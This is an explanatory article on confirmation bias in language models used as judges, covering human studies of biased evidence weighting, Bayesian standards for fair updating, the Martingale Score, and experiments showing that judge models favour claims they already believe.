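# One-sided use of evidence by AI judges on disputed questions

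## Judge models, disputed questions and biased reasoning in people

A judge model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score, compare or rule on work such as an essay, a factual claim, a debate transcript or another model's answer. Some of this work concerns disputed questions, on which informed people or large parts of the public disagree. On these questions, a judge can search mainly for evidence that supports the side it already favours (biased search), or give evidence for that side more weight than equally strong evidence against it (biased weighting). Psychologists studied both faults in people long before language models existed. They call both confirmation bias, which means searching for or weighing evidence in a way that protects a belief already held or suggested.

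### What a judge model does

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a one-line formula:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the item under evaluation, and $C$ is the context around it, such as instructions, scoring criteria or earlier conversation. The user chooses how to join the two, and $\oplus$ stands for that method. $P_{LLM}$ is the probability function that the model defines over possible continuations, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting verdict, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The verdict depends on the whole input, so a stray remark in $C$ about which answer is right can bias the score even if $x$ stays the same.

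In an invented example, a student writes that cities should ban cars from their centres because shops on one pedestrian street gained customers after a ban. A judge model, prompted to score the argument from 1 to 10 for relevance and strength of support, returns a 4 with the explanation that one street is weak evidence for a policy covering every city.

Checking a claim against documents is usually a yes-or-no task. In one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the model is given an article and a sentence and must judge whether the article supports the sentence. If the sentence is "the vaccine halved hospital admissions" and the article reports a 30% fall, the right answer is no, regardless of what the model learned about vaccines in training.

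A model judging a debate compares both sides' speeches on, say, lowering the voting age to 16, and names the winner. Gu and colleagues describe a version of this kind of comparison with two options, one that adds a tie, and one that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". With only two options, the model has to favour a side even when the speeches are equally strong.

These formats sometimes give conflicting results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a model may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 when it scores them separately, then fail to prefer A when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A single lopsided verdict is therefore poor evidence of bias towards a side, because some of the lopsidedness will be inconsistency. A researcher needs many comparisons to distinguish inconsistency from bias.

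People use judge models anyway because expert graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures are little help in deciding whether an argument is sound. Those measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that a text shares with a reference text.

As of 2026, developers use judge models to rank or score candidate answers during training, then adjust the new model towards the answers that scored well. Benchmark builders use them to grade open-ended answers that have no answer key. On online platforms, they help moderators decide whether a post breaks a written rule, and in fact-checking, they compare claims with retrieved sources. A one-sided judge would arguably do the most lasting damage in training, because a model trained on its scores could learn to avoid the arguments the judge marks down.

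### Three kinds of disputed question

Some questions remain publicly contested after the evidence has settled them. For example, American liberals and conservatives still disagree about whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, though the scientific evidence firmly supports the claim that it is. A fair judge should say that the claim is true rather than give each side half the points for the sake of balance. It should also score arguments separately from their conclusions. An essay that argues for human-caused warming by blaming carbon emissions for one hot afternoon should lose marks for bad reasoning, even though its conclusion is true.

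Other questions are empirically open, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Chan and Oxley (2004), in *The deterrent effect of capital punishment*, surveyed 74 research projects published between 1952 and 2003, and the majority found no deterrent effect on homicide. The literature leans against deterrence, but counting studies cannot settle the question if the studies share the same weaknesses. The US National Academies list several: limited data, the many other things that make murder rates differ between places and periods, and the possibility that homicide rates affect how states administer the penalty. A fair judge would report both the lean and the doubt. More importantly, it would raise the same objection to a study whatever the study found. For example, if it thought differences between states undermined a finding of deterrence, it would also discount the opposite finding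 from a study with the same design.

Other disputes depend on values. Ehrlich, an economist, remarks in his empirical study *The Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* that the moral and philosophical arguments over the death penalty have hardly changed since the debate began. A regression cannot settle whether a state may kill a murderer if doing so saves lives. A judge model can still check the factual premises, look for contradictions, and note whether a speaker has answered the best objection. If it must name a winner, it can rule on how well each side argued and leave open which side is right.

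Real disputes mix these kinds of question. "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" contains both the deterrence question and the moral one, and people who agree about either may still disagree about abolition. A judge can also go wrong before weighing any evidence, by misclassifying the question. It may treat a settled question as open, which produces false balance, or an open question as settled, which makes harsh treatment of one side seem reasonable. The second error causes much of the difficulty in telling bias from reasonable scepticism.

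### Search, weighting and reporting

A judge with a search engine handles a disputed question in three stages, and it can fail at any of them. It looks for evidence, decides how much each piece should count, and tells the reader what it found. A judge that receives fixed documents skips the first stage.

Suppose a judge model with a search tool has to rule on the claim that the death penalty deters murder. It can find ten studies of similar quality, five on each side.

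In one run, the model searches for "evidence that the death penalty fails to deter" and opens all five studies that found no deterrence and one that found some. It applies the same standards to all six and describes each accurately. Only the search is one-sided, but the ruling will still lean heavily against deterrence, and checking each sentence against the sources will find no errors.

In another run, the model opens all ten studies. It dismisses the five pro-deterrence studies because states differ in ways the researchers could not measure, but it does not hold the same weakness against the other five. The model searches evenly and reports its reasoning fully and honestly, so the fault is in how it weighs the studies.

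The model could also open all ten studies, score each by the same standard, and reach equal totals for the two sides, but then write a ruling that describes the five studies against deterrence at length and mentions none of the others. The scores would be sound, but someone who read only the ruling would be misled.

All three runs might end with the verdict "mostly false", so a reader cannot tell from the verdict alone which fault produced it. To detect biased search, a researcher needs a record of the queries and the pages opened. To detect biased weighting, the researcher can change a study's conclusion, keep its method the same and compare the scores. To detect one-sided reporting, the researcher has to compare the ruling with the material that went into it.

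People show something like each of these faults. Research on one-sided search goes back to Wason's number task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples. On weighting, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for refutations, and judged those arguments weaker. They were biased even though they studied the opposing arguments more closely. The nearest human parallel to one-sided reporting is selective memory. Roberts (1984), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, tested 77 volunteers and found that readers of an article on the death penalty recalled more of what supported their own view. Memory differs from reporting, though, and when a judge model still has the whole article in its input, forgetting is a less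 plausible explanation for leaving half of it out.

Judge models have other known biases unrelated to the side an argument takes. They may favour the first answer, the longer answer, or text they generated themselves. Any of these can be mistaken for bias towards a side. For example, a judge that favours the first answer will appear to favour the motion if its supporters always speak first, and a judge that favours length will appear to favour scepticism if the sceptical essays are longer. The controls are simple in principle. Researchers can swap the order of the answers, match their lengths, and have the judge score work by several authors. A judge's bias towards its own output is the hardest to isolate, because text a model generated may also argue for the side that model favours.

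### The capital punishment experiment of 1979

Most research on biased weighting builds on an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, which studied how people with opposite convictions respond to the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against.

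Each student read about two studies of deterrence that the experimenters had made up. One followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. One of the two concluded that the penalty deters murder, and the other that it does not. In one version, the murder rate was higher in the death-penalty state in eight of ten neighbouring pairs, and critics complained that ten different pairs might have shown the opposite. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a general liking for one method could not explain the results. They also varied the order of the studies.

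The students first saw a card giving only the result of one study, and marked how far it had changed their attitude to capital punishment and their belief that it deters crime. They then read about the study's method and data, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Next, they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8, wrote a short explanation, and marked the change in their views again. They repeated the procedure with the opposing study. The average ratings were as follows.

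| Rating | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Persuasiveness of the study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Persuasiveness of the study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the two studies about three points apart and opponents about two, with each group favouring the study that agreed with it. Opponents thought little of either study, rating the one that agreed with them at roughly zero and the other about two points lower. Biased weighting is a gap between two ratings, and it can exist without any enthusiasm for the favoured side.

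After reading the same two studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further towards it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. When they had seen only the bare results, both groups reported moving in the direction each result pointed. Even opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty after the pro-deterrence finding. But once they had read the details and criticisms of that study, they reported a shift of 0.9 points the other way. Supporters reversed in the same way over the study that found no deterrence. The extra detail seems to have given each group the means to explain away the unwelcome finding.

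The ratings deserve more trust than the attitude changes. Students rated the studies directly, whereas the attitude changes are the students' own reports of how far their views had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, later concluded that genuine polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Whether the students were irrational to rate the studies unequally is a separate question. The design is attractive for work on judge models because a researcher can easily give a model the same two studies and ask for the same ratings. It doesn't test how people search for evidence, since the experimenters gave every student the material to read.

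### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The pattern Lord and colleagues found in people's ratings could have more than one cause. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the evidence that people's wishes are sometimes the cause. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. In her account, both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and methods a person uses. People with an accuracy goal use those they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Kunda called both motivated reasoning, but the term now often covers only reasoning towards a desired conclusion.

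Kunda argued that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the desired conclusion if they cannot. In her example, a person who hopes for academic success recalls more of his past successes than his failures, works out a theory of why his personality suits him to study, and feels that he has looked at the matter fairly. He does not notice that he also knows enough to argue the opposite. Kunda used a borrowed phrase, the "illusion of objectivity", for this effect, which explains why researchers learn little by asking people whether they were biased.

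Kunda took seriously an argument, made by critics in the 1970s, that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. A student who sincerely believes that executions deter murder may find a contrary study implausible because it conflicts with his other beliefs, even if he doesn't want any particular conclusion to be true. The 1979 ratings are consistent with both explanations. The ambiguity is worse with judge models, because a low score for one side's evidence does not show that the model wanted a particular conclusion. "Biased weighting" describes what a judge does with evidence. Calling it "motivated reasoning" also makes a claim about the cause, which requires separate evidence.

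An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to be accurate. In several experiments in Kunda's review, similar measures helped people. Participants in a simulated murder trial relied less on whatever evidence came first if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. Being told afterwards, but before giving a verdict, made no difference. In other experiments, incentives or appeals to be accurate left the bias in place. Kunda's explanation was that trying harder helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. Trying harder can also make judgments worse. People who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about that person, apparently because they were thinking harder. Telling a judge model to "judge impartially" resembles these appeals, and the human results are mixed enough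 that its effect needs testing.

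## When unequal treatment of evidence is an error

The students in the 1979 capital punishment experiment rated the study that supported their view higher than the one that opposed it. Whether that was a mistake depends on how a fair reader would have treated the same two studies. The usual standard comes from probability theory, which separates how probable a claim was before considering the evidence from how much the evidence should change that probability.

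### Bayes' rule and a one-sided version of it

Let $H$ be a claim, such as "the death penalty deters murder", and $E$ a piece of evidence. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the judge sees the evidence. The fraction beside it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds the judge should hold after seeing the evidence. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If two studies are connected only through the truth of the claim, the judge can multiply the prior odds by one study's ratio and then by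 the other's.

Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and reads two studies with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. The supporting study raises the odds to 12 to 1, about 92%, and the opposing study returns them to 4 to 1. A judge that started at 20% would also end at 20%. Two fair judges can therefore still disagree after any amount of balanced evidence, but in this simple setting the evidence should not increase their disagreement.

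A one-sided judge follows an altered rule:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times L_{\text{for}}^{\,a}\times L_{\text{against}}^{\,b}$$

Here $L_{\text{for}}$ is the likelihood ratio of the study that supports the judge's view, $L_{\text{against}}$ is that of the study that opposes it, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the judge gives them. Setting both weights to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A judge with $a=1$ and $b=1/2$ halves the weight of the opposing study on a logarithmic scale. The study's ratio of 1/3 becomes about 0.58, the odds become 4 × 3 × 0.58, or about 6.9, and the judge ends at 87%. A judge that started at 20% and used the same weights would fall to 13%. After five such pairs of studies, the first judge would reach 98% on evidence that should have left it at 80%.

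If both weights were 1/2, the judge would stay at 80%. It would underreact to all the evidence, which is a fault, but it would treat the two sides alike. Biased weighting is the difference between $a$ and $b$.

Economists estimate weights like these from people's answers. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) asked participants to guess the share of red balls in an urn from a series of draws, which let him compare each guess with the correct answer. His model has separate weights for the prior and for the two kinds of draw, plus a term for how well the draws fit what the participant already believed. When the model included only a few biases, participants as a group seemed to read too much into the draws. That result disappeared when he added more biases, such as overreacting to streaks. An AI judge could likewise give opposing evidence low weight because of the order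 of the material rather than because it is protecting a belief.

### How a fair judge can rate two sources unequally

Bayes' rule governs how a judge should update its belief in a claim. Rating a source's quality is a separate judgment, and a fair judge can give very different ratings to two sources that deserve the same weight in that update.

Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5. If it is reliable, it reports the truth about the claim, and if not, it reports "true" or "false" at random with equal probability. When the claim is true, the source reports "true" with probability 0.75, of which 0.5 comes from the chance that it is reliable and 0.25 from random reports that happen to be correct. When the claim is false, it reports "true" with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a "true" report is therefore 3, and that of a "false" report is 1/3.

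A judge that starts at 80% should expect a "true" report 65% of the time. In 40% of all cases the claim is true and the source is reliable, so a "true" report raises the probability that the source is reliable to 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. The judge should expect a "false" report 35% of the time. In only 10% of all cases is the claim false and the source reliable, so a "false" report lowers that probability to 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. The judge is being fair when it concludes that a source that contradicts a probably true claim was probably guessing, much as people doubt a thermometer that shows 40°C in a snowstorm.

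Yet if one such source reports "true" and another reports "false", the ratios of 3 and 1/3 still cancel and the judge stays at 80%. After seeing both reports, it should rate the first source 53% reliable and the second 13%. Both figures are lower than before because the sources contradict each other, so at most one can be reliable. The judge should therefore trust the first source far more than the second without changing its estimate for the claim.

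The judge makes an error if it uses its belief twice, first to lower its estimate of a source's reliability and then, through that lower estimate, to support the same belief. Suppose it revises the sources' reliability to 62% and 29%, then uses these figures to reweigh their reports. A "true" report from a source with reliability $r$ has a likelihood ratio of $(1+r)/(1-r)$. The congenial report would now have a ratio of 4.2 and the uncongenial one 1/1.8, and the judge would end at 90% confidence.

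Lord and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 1979. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that Lord and colleagues accepted that people may reasonably think less of studies that contradict a well-founded expectation, and compared this to doubting reports of virgin births. They faulted the students for then using the studies they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount those studies. In the source example, too, a net shift in belief after balanced evidence proves bias, but a gap in ratings does not.

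### The dispute over rational scepticism

Scientists also give higher ratings to research reports that agree with what they already believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this in an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Among the graduate students, the difference in ratings was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

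The source example predicts that last result, so it need not be a sign of dogmatism. A judge at 50% would rate the two sources equally, while a judge at 95% would put the source it agrees with at 66% and the one it disagrees with at 9%. Koehler's ratings could therefore have come from either a fair reader or a biased one. Jern and colleagues cite his work to support what they call a general consensus that such unequal ratings can be rational.

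Researchers in several disciplines, including the philosopher Thomas Kelly in 2008, have asked how much people's prior beliefs should affect their treatment of new evidence. One defence of unequal treatment is that a reader with limited time has reason to check a surprising study harder, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a mistake, and any flaws the reader finds are real. But a study that fits the reader's beliefs may have just as many flaws. A reader who finds three flaws in one study after an hour and none in the other after five minutes has learned little about which is better. This defence is weaker for a judge model, which can apply the same list of checks to both studies in little extra time.

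Jern and colleagues also argued that two people can read the same evidence, change their beliefs in opposite directions, and both be reasonable. They showed that this cannot happen if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, but can happen if some other factor affects what the evidence means. In their example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who plays better.

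Jern and colleagues applied the idea to the death penalty. Suppose a reader, Alice, thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime and 80% likely that the experts' consensus is against deterrence. She assumes that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct result if the consensus is right, but only a 50% chance if the consensus is wrong, because of the researchers' own bias. She then reads one study on each side. Two studies disagree half the time if each is 50% accurate, but only 18% of the time if each is 90% accurate, so the conflict is evidence that the consensus is wrong. Because Alice thinks the consensus is probably against deterrence, the conflict also supports deterrence. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, she should move from 80% to about 88%, which is almost exactly where the one-sided judge ended up, even though she has broken no rule.

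Jern and colleagues claimed only that the original 1979 experiment cannot rule out that the students reasoned this way. That is a fair criticism of the experiment but weak evidence that the students were rational. To test the idea more directly, they asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was and then two contradictory test results. In one condition, the figures meant that a fair reader should become more certain of the likelier class. When participants were told that the tests could not both be accurate and had to choose between them, 43% did become more certain, against 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues called this "qualified support", which seems right, because people were sensitive to the background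 facts but many did not follow the calculation.

Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* that accounts of this kind leave out the fact that is hardest to explain: people can often predict which way their opinions will go. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must equal the average of the opinions they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Alice obeys this rule. She is now at 80%, and would rise to 96% after two studies that found deterrence, rise to 88% after a mixed pair, and fall to 54% after two studies that found none. The weighted average of these outcomes is 80%, so she cannot know beforehand that reading about the death penalty will leave her more convinced. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that ideological sorting makes people's belief changes predictable. He rejects the standard assumptions and still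 thinks that polarisation can be rational, but someone who keeps those assumptions should treat predictable changes in opinion as a sign of error.

### Predictable drift and mixed evidence

Alice's case shows that two symptoms of confirmation bias do not always occur together. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) use *confirmatory updating* to mean that belief in the side already favoured rises on average, over all the evidence that might arrive. They use *confirmatory reading of mixed evidence* to mean that this belief rises after one piece of evidence on each side. Noor and Yang study reasoners who follow Bayes' rule but do not fully trust what they have been told about where the evidence comes from, and who therefore place some probability on a different account.

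Suppose reports on a set of claims are 90% accurate, but the judge thinks each report has a 50% chance of being no better than a coin toss. It will then treat every report as 70% accurate. Two opposing reports on the same claim still cancel out, so the judge does not misread mixed evidence. Now suppose the judge sees one report on each of many claims. It gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and 80% of them are true. It expects 38% of the reports to say "false", but only 26% do, so its average estimate rises from 80% to 83%. The judge treats both sides alike, and the drift comes entirely from being too cautious about good evidence.

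A judge will read mixed evidence as confirming its view only if it suspects one side's sources more than the other's. If it believed there was an even chance that any report came from a source that always reports "false", it would discount "false" reports and take "true" reports very seriously. One report on each side would then raise its belief from 80% to about 95%. Noor and Yang show that, in their model, supporters and opponents can each read the same mixed pair of reports as favouring their own side only if the two groups have different suspicions about the sources. A judge model that distrusts industry-funded studies of a product may have good reason to, but a researcher who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether the distrust is justified or prejudiced. To find out, the researcher has to control what the judge is told about the sources or ask what it assumes about them.

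### Three tests

These results suggest three tests that researchers can apply to any judge, each with its own innocent explanations for failure.

One test is to have the judge score two versions of a study that differ only in their conclusion. If the scores differ, the conclusion affected them, but a fair judge may also score the versions differently if asked whether the study is probably right. The researcher can instead ask a question to which the conclusion is irrelevant, such as whether the design accounts for differences between states. Another option is to ask how probable the result would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. When the two versions are equally strong, the ratios of these two probabilities should be reciprocals, like 3 and 1/3. If they are 3 and 1/1.7, the judge is discounting one side, and it needs a reason for doing so that doesn't depend on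 disliking the result.

One test is to record the judge's belief, supply equally strong evidence on both sides, and ask again to see whether the belief has changed. Evidence that is really balanced can be hard to construct. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, passages that supported the right answer together with contradictory versions of half the sentences. The models' confidence usually rose, in almost the same way as it did with the supporting passages alone. But there was about twice as much support as contradiction, so a fair judge might also have grown more confident.

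The direction of movement also matters, because a judge that gives too little weight to its own prior will drift towards 50%, which is the opposite of protecting a belief. For example, a judge that halves its prior log-odds will go from 80% to 67% after balanced evidence. Researchers also need to vary the order of the evidence, and to ask some judges twice with no evidence in between, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

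**Check whether current belief predicts later change.** It should not. If a judge at 80% could work out that further reading would on average take it to 87%, it would already have reason to be at 87%. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

$$E[\Delta b\mid b]=0$$

Here $b$ is the judge's current belief and $\Delta b$ is the change that follows. The test needs many questions because any single change might be a sensible response to good evidence. A judge like Alice, who moves after a mixed pair, can still pass. The over-cautious judge fails even though it favours neither side, so failure shows only that a judge is departing from Bayes' rule or misjudging how good its evidence is. A researcher needs one of the other tests to establish that the judge treats the sides unequally.

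### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the third test into a measurement for language models. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about a question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeat this over more than a hundred questions. They then fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b=\beta_1 b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\epsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the slope, $\beta_1$. If it is zero, the starting belief does not linearly predict the change. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.9 will change by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. The score leaves out the constant $\beta_0$, so a judge that drifted towards "true" by the same amount on every question would score zero,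 even though its drift would be predictable.

The researchers tested six models, all since overtaken by newer ones: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers ran each set-up with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to stick to the initial view.

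With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on the Reddit questions, where many disputes depend on values. Each score measures a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer. In debates, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, though many of the scores on paper decisions did.

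The critical-thinking prompt made little difference. Scores averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 without any prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. Even the prompt to stick to the initial view raised the average only to 0.082. All three negative scores under chain of thought came from that prompt, each on paper decisions. Either the prompts barely changed how the models reasoned, or the score is not very sensitive to such changes.

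On forecasting questions, whose answers later became known, set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. This is the best evidence that the score measures a real fault, because a model could otherwise look entrenched by starting with a cautious answer and growing more confident for good reasons. The link is still a correlation across set-ups, and He and colleagues did not find it for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy to serve as right answers.

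He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each stage of a model's reasoning and score how strongly it expressed a view. These scores depend on the model's wording and don't directly measure its internal beliefs, a weakness that matters especially for judge models. If a model starts tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion, its score will rise even if nothing else about its view has changed. Other models' scores correlated well with GPT-4o's, as did those of two people who each checked about twenty questions, but all of them were reading the same prose. The study also covers only how models reason from their own thoughts, and leaves their response to new outside evidence for later work. Its results show that a model's starting view often predicts where its reasoning will go, but not that a judge given two equally good studies would mark one of them down.

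### Working without an agreed right answer

On a disputed question, researchers often have no correct verdict to compare with the judge's. They have three main ways to deal with this, and each has a drawback.

Researchers can invent the facts, as Jern and colleagues did with their diseases. They then control the prior probabilities and the strength of the evidence, and can calculate exactly what a fair judge should conclude. But the judge has no existing belief to protect. A model's training data includes a great deal about the death penalty and nothing about an imaginary disease, so perfect reasoning about the disease is weak evidence of how the model would treat studies of deterrence. The 1979 death penalty experiment is a compromise that uses invented studies on a real topic. Readers bring real beliefs to it, but they also bring knowledge of the field, which may justify some of their unequal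 treatment of the studies.

Swapping the sides and computing a Martingale Score both compare a judge with itself, so these consistency tests don't need a right answer and work on moral questions as well as factual ones. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a model that gave every claim a probability of 80% and ignored all evidence would keep the same estimate after balanced evidence and show no predictable change. Researchers therefore also need to check that strong evidence changes the judge's estimate when it should.

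The remaining option is to use settled claims that the public still disputes, such as human-caused global warming. Researchers can then count wrong verdicts while testing the judge on the kind of arguments people really make. But they can't cleanly separate fairness from knowledge. A model may reach the right verdict because it remembers the answer, even if it weighed the evidence badly or not at all, and it may have good reason to distrust a study that contradicts decades of research. Knowing the right answer also doesn't explain why people react differently to the same evidence. *Rational Irrationality*, a paper on polarised beliefs about climate change, proposes fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to identify what contributes to the split. A judge that handles settled claims well may also behave differently on an open question such as deterrence, where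 it has no established answer to recall.

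## Experiments that change only the conclusion or the source

To test for biased weighting, a researcher can give a judge a matched pair of texts that differ only in the side they take, then compare the scores. The researcher can also keep the text the same and change only the author's name. Researchers have found large effects in judge models with both kinds of experiment. It is harder to say how many of these effects are errors, because a judge that marks down a false claim may be doing what its user wants.

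### Bare assertions and their negations

For *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. They classed 473 claims as subjective, 442 as misinformation and 348 as harmful. The harmful claims include stereotypes about social groups. The arguments range from a single unsupported sentence to a well-made case. The researchers had 15 models score arguments for persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

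The simplest comparison uses a claim and its negation, each stated in one sentence with no support. In one example, a model rated the persuasiveness of "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" as 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" as 6. It explained that the second sentence was persuasive because it relied on evidence and scientific consensus, though the sentence cites neither. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

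The gap appeared in every model. For harmful claims, under the first of four prompts, the negated version scored higher by an average of 0.78 points in Qwen3-4B, 1.57 in GPT-4o mini and 2.56 in Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gaps, about 3.4 of the six points between the lowest and highest scores, came from misinformation claims. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Gemma 2 had almost the same gap at 9 billion parameters as at 27 billion, Qwen2.5 had a wider gap at 32 billion than at 7 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 had a gap of 2.51, near the top of the range.

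The four prompts included an instruction to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, but none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. In one fully trained model, Tulu 3, the misinformation gap stayed between 2.97 and 3.42 points with every prompt. Zahraei and colleagues report that explicit instructions to judge independently made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make it worse in about half of conditions by chance, so the figures suggest that the instructions did very little. The critical-thinking prompt that He and colleagues tried in their work on the Martingale Score had a similarly small effect.

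The researchers also read the reasons that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases, the model cited particular studies or institutions that the assertion never mentioned. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it wrote that the assertion had no evidence. For example, one model gave a 6 to "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act", writing that the assertion had no supporting evidence but was a generally accepted truth.

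The 88% is a share of these high scores, not of all judgments. It still shows that the models could usually spot what was missing, so a prompt that reminds a judge to look for evidence is unlikely to help much. The failure comes later, when the model turns its assessment into a number.

### Essays, debates and supplied documents

Persuasiveness is hard to score, so Zahraei and colleagues tried three other tasks. They tested seven models, using 100 misinformation claims and 100 harmful stereotypes.

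In the essay task, the models gave 16,800 ratings of the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but reached different conclusions. In the debate task, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false side. The researchers collected 8,400 ratings and swapped the order of the speakers to check that order did not explain the ratings. In the fact-checking task, each model received an authoritative document that supported a claim, and the researchers counted how often the model overrode the document because the claim contradicted its training. This task produced 11,200 judgments. The results for four of the models were as follows.

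| Model | Overrode the document (misinformation) | Points lost by a good essay for a harmful claim | Debate points gained by the true side (harmful claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 90% | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 19% | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The models rank differently across tasks. Llama overrode almost nine in ten documents but barely penalised essays for their conclusions, while GPT-4o mini accepted most of the documents and penalised the essays heavily. The comparison is rough because the columns use different sets of claims. Still, a developer who checks a judge on one of these tasks learns little about how it will do on another.

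The fact-checking figures are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the document argues that vaccines cause autism. If the user asks whether the document supports that claim, the right answer is yes. If the user asks whether the claim is true, a good fact-checker should override the document. In that case, OLMo's 19% might be a sign of gullibility rather than fairness. A useful judge must be able to answer both questions, and a single override rate cannot show whether it can. In the abstract of their published paper, Zahraei and colleagues cite only the essay and debate tasks as confirmation of their main result, which seems the right choice.

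Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not reliably help. It widened the gap in 40% of conditions, again roughly what chance would produce, but some changes were too large to dismiss. For example, the true side's advantage in OLMo's debate scores rose from 0.36 points to 2.86. When models explained such scores, they cited the factual accuracy of the speeches rather than how well the debaters argued.

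### Is the judge simply tracking truth?

One objection is that these judges are behaving sensibly. Nobody who knows what bleach does will find a bleach cure persuasive, however well someone argues for it. As the probability theory shows, a fair reader can also think less of a source for contradicting a well-founded belief. Developers may want this behaviour, because a judge that gave the top score to an eloquent case for drinking bleach would be a poor choice for training another model.

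The objection explains why the bleach cure scored 1, but not why the bare denial scored 6. The denial was true, but it came with no argument. The models had also been told to set agreement aside, and human raters managed to do so. The inflated scores for unsupported true claims are therefore better evidence of bias than the low scores for false ones.

The objection is stronger against the essay and debate results, because two texts can have the same structure without offering equally good evidence. For example, two essays on vaccines and autism could match sentence for sentence, except that one says several large studies found no link and the other says several large studies found one. The studies cited in the second essay do not exist, so a judge is right to mark it down for false premises if the task was to assess the essay as a whole. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need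 essays whose premises are equally true, or open questions with real evidence on both sides.

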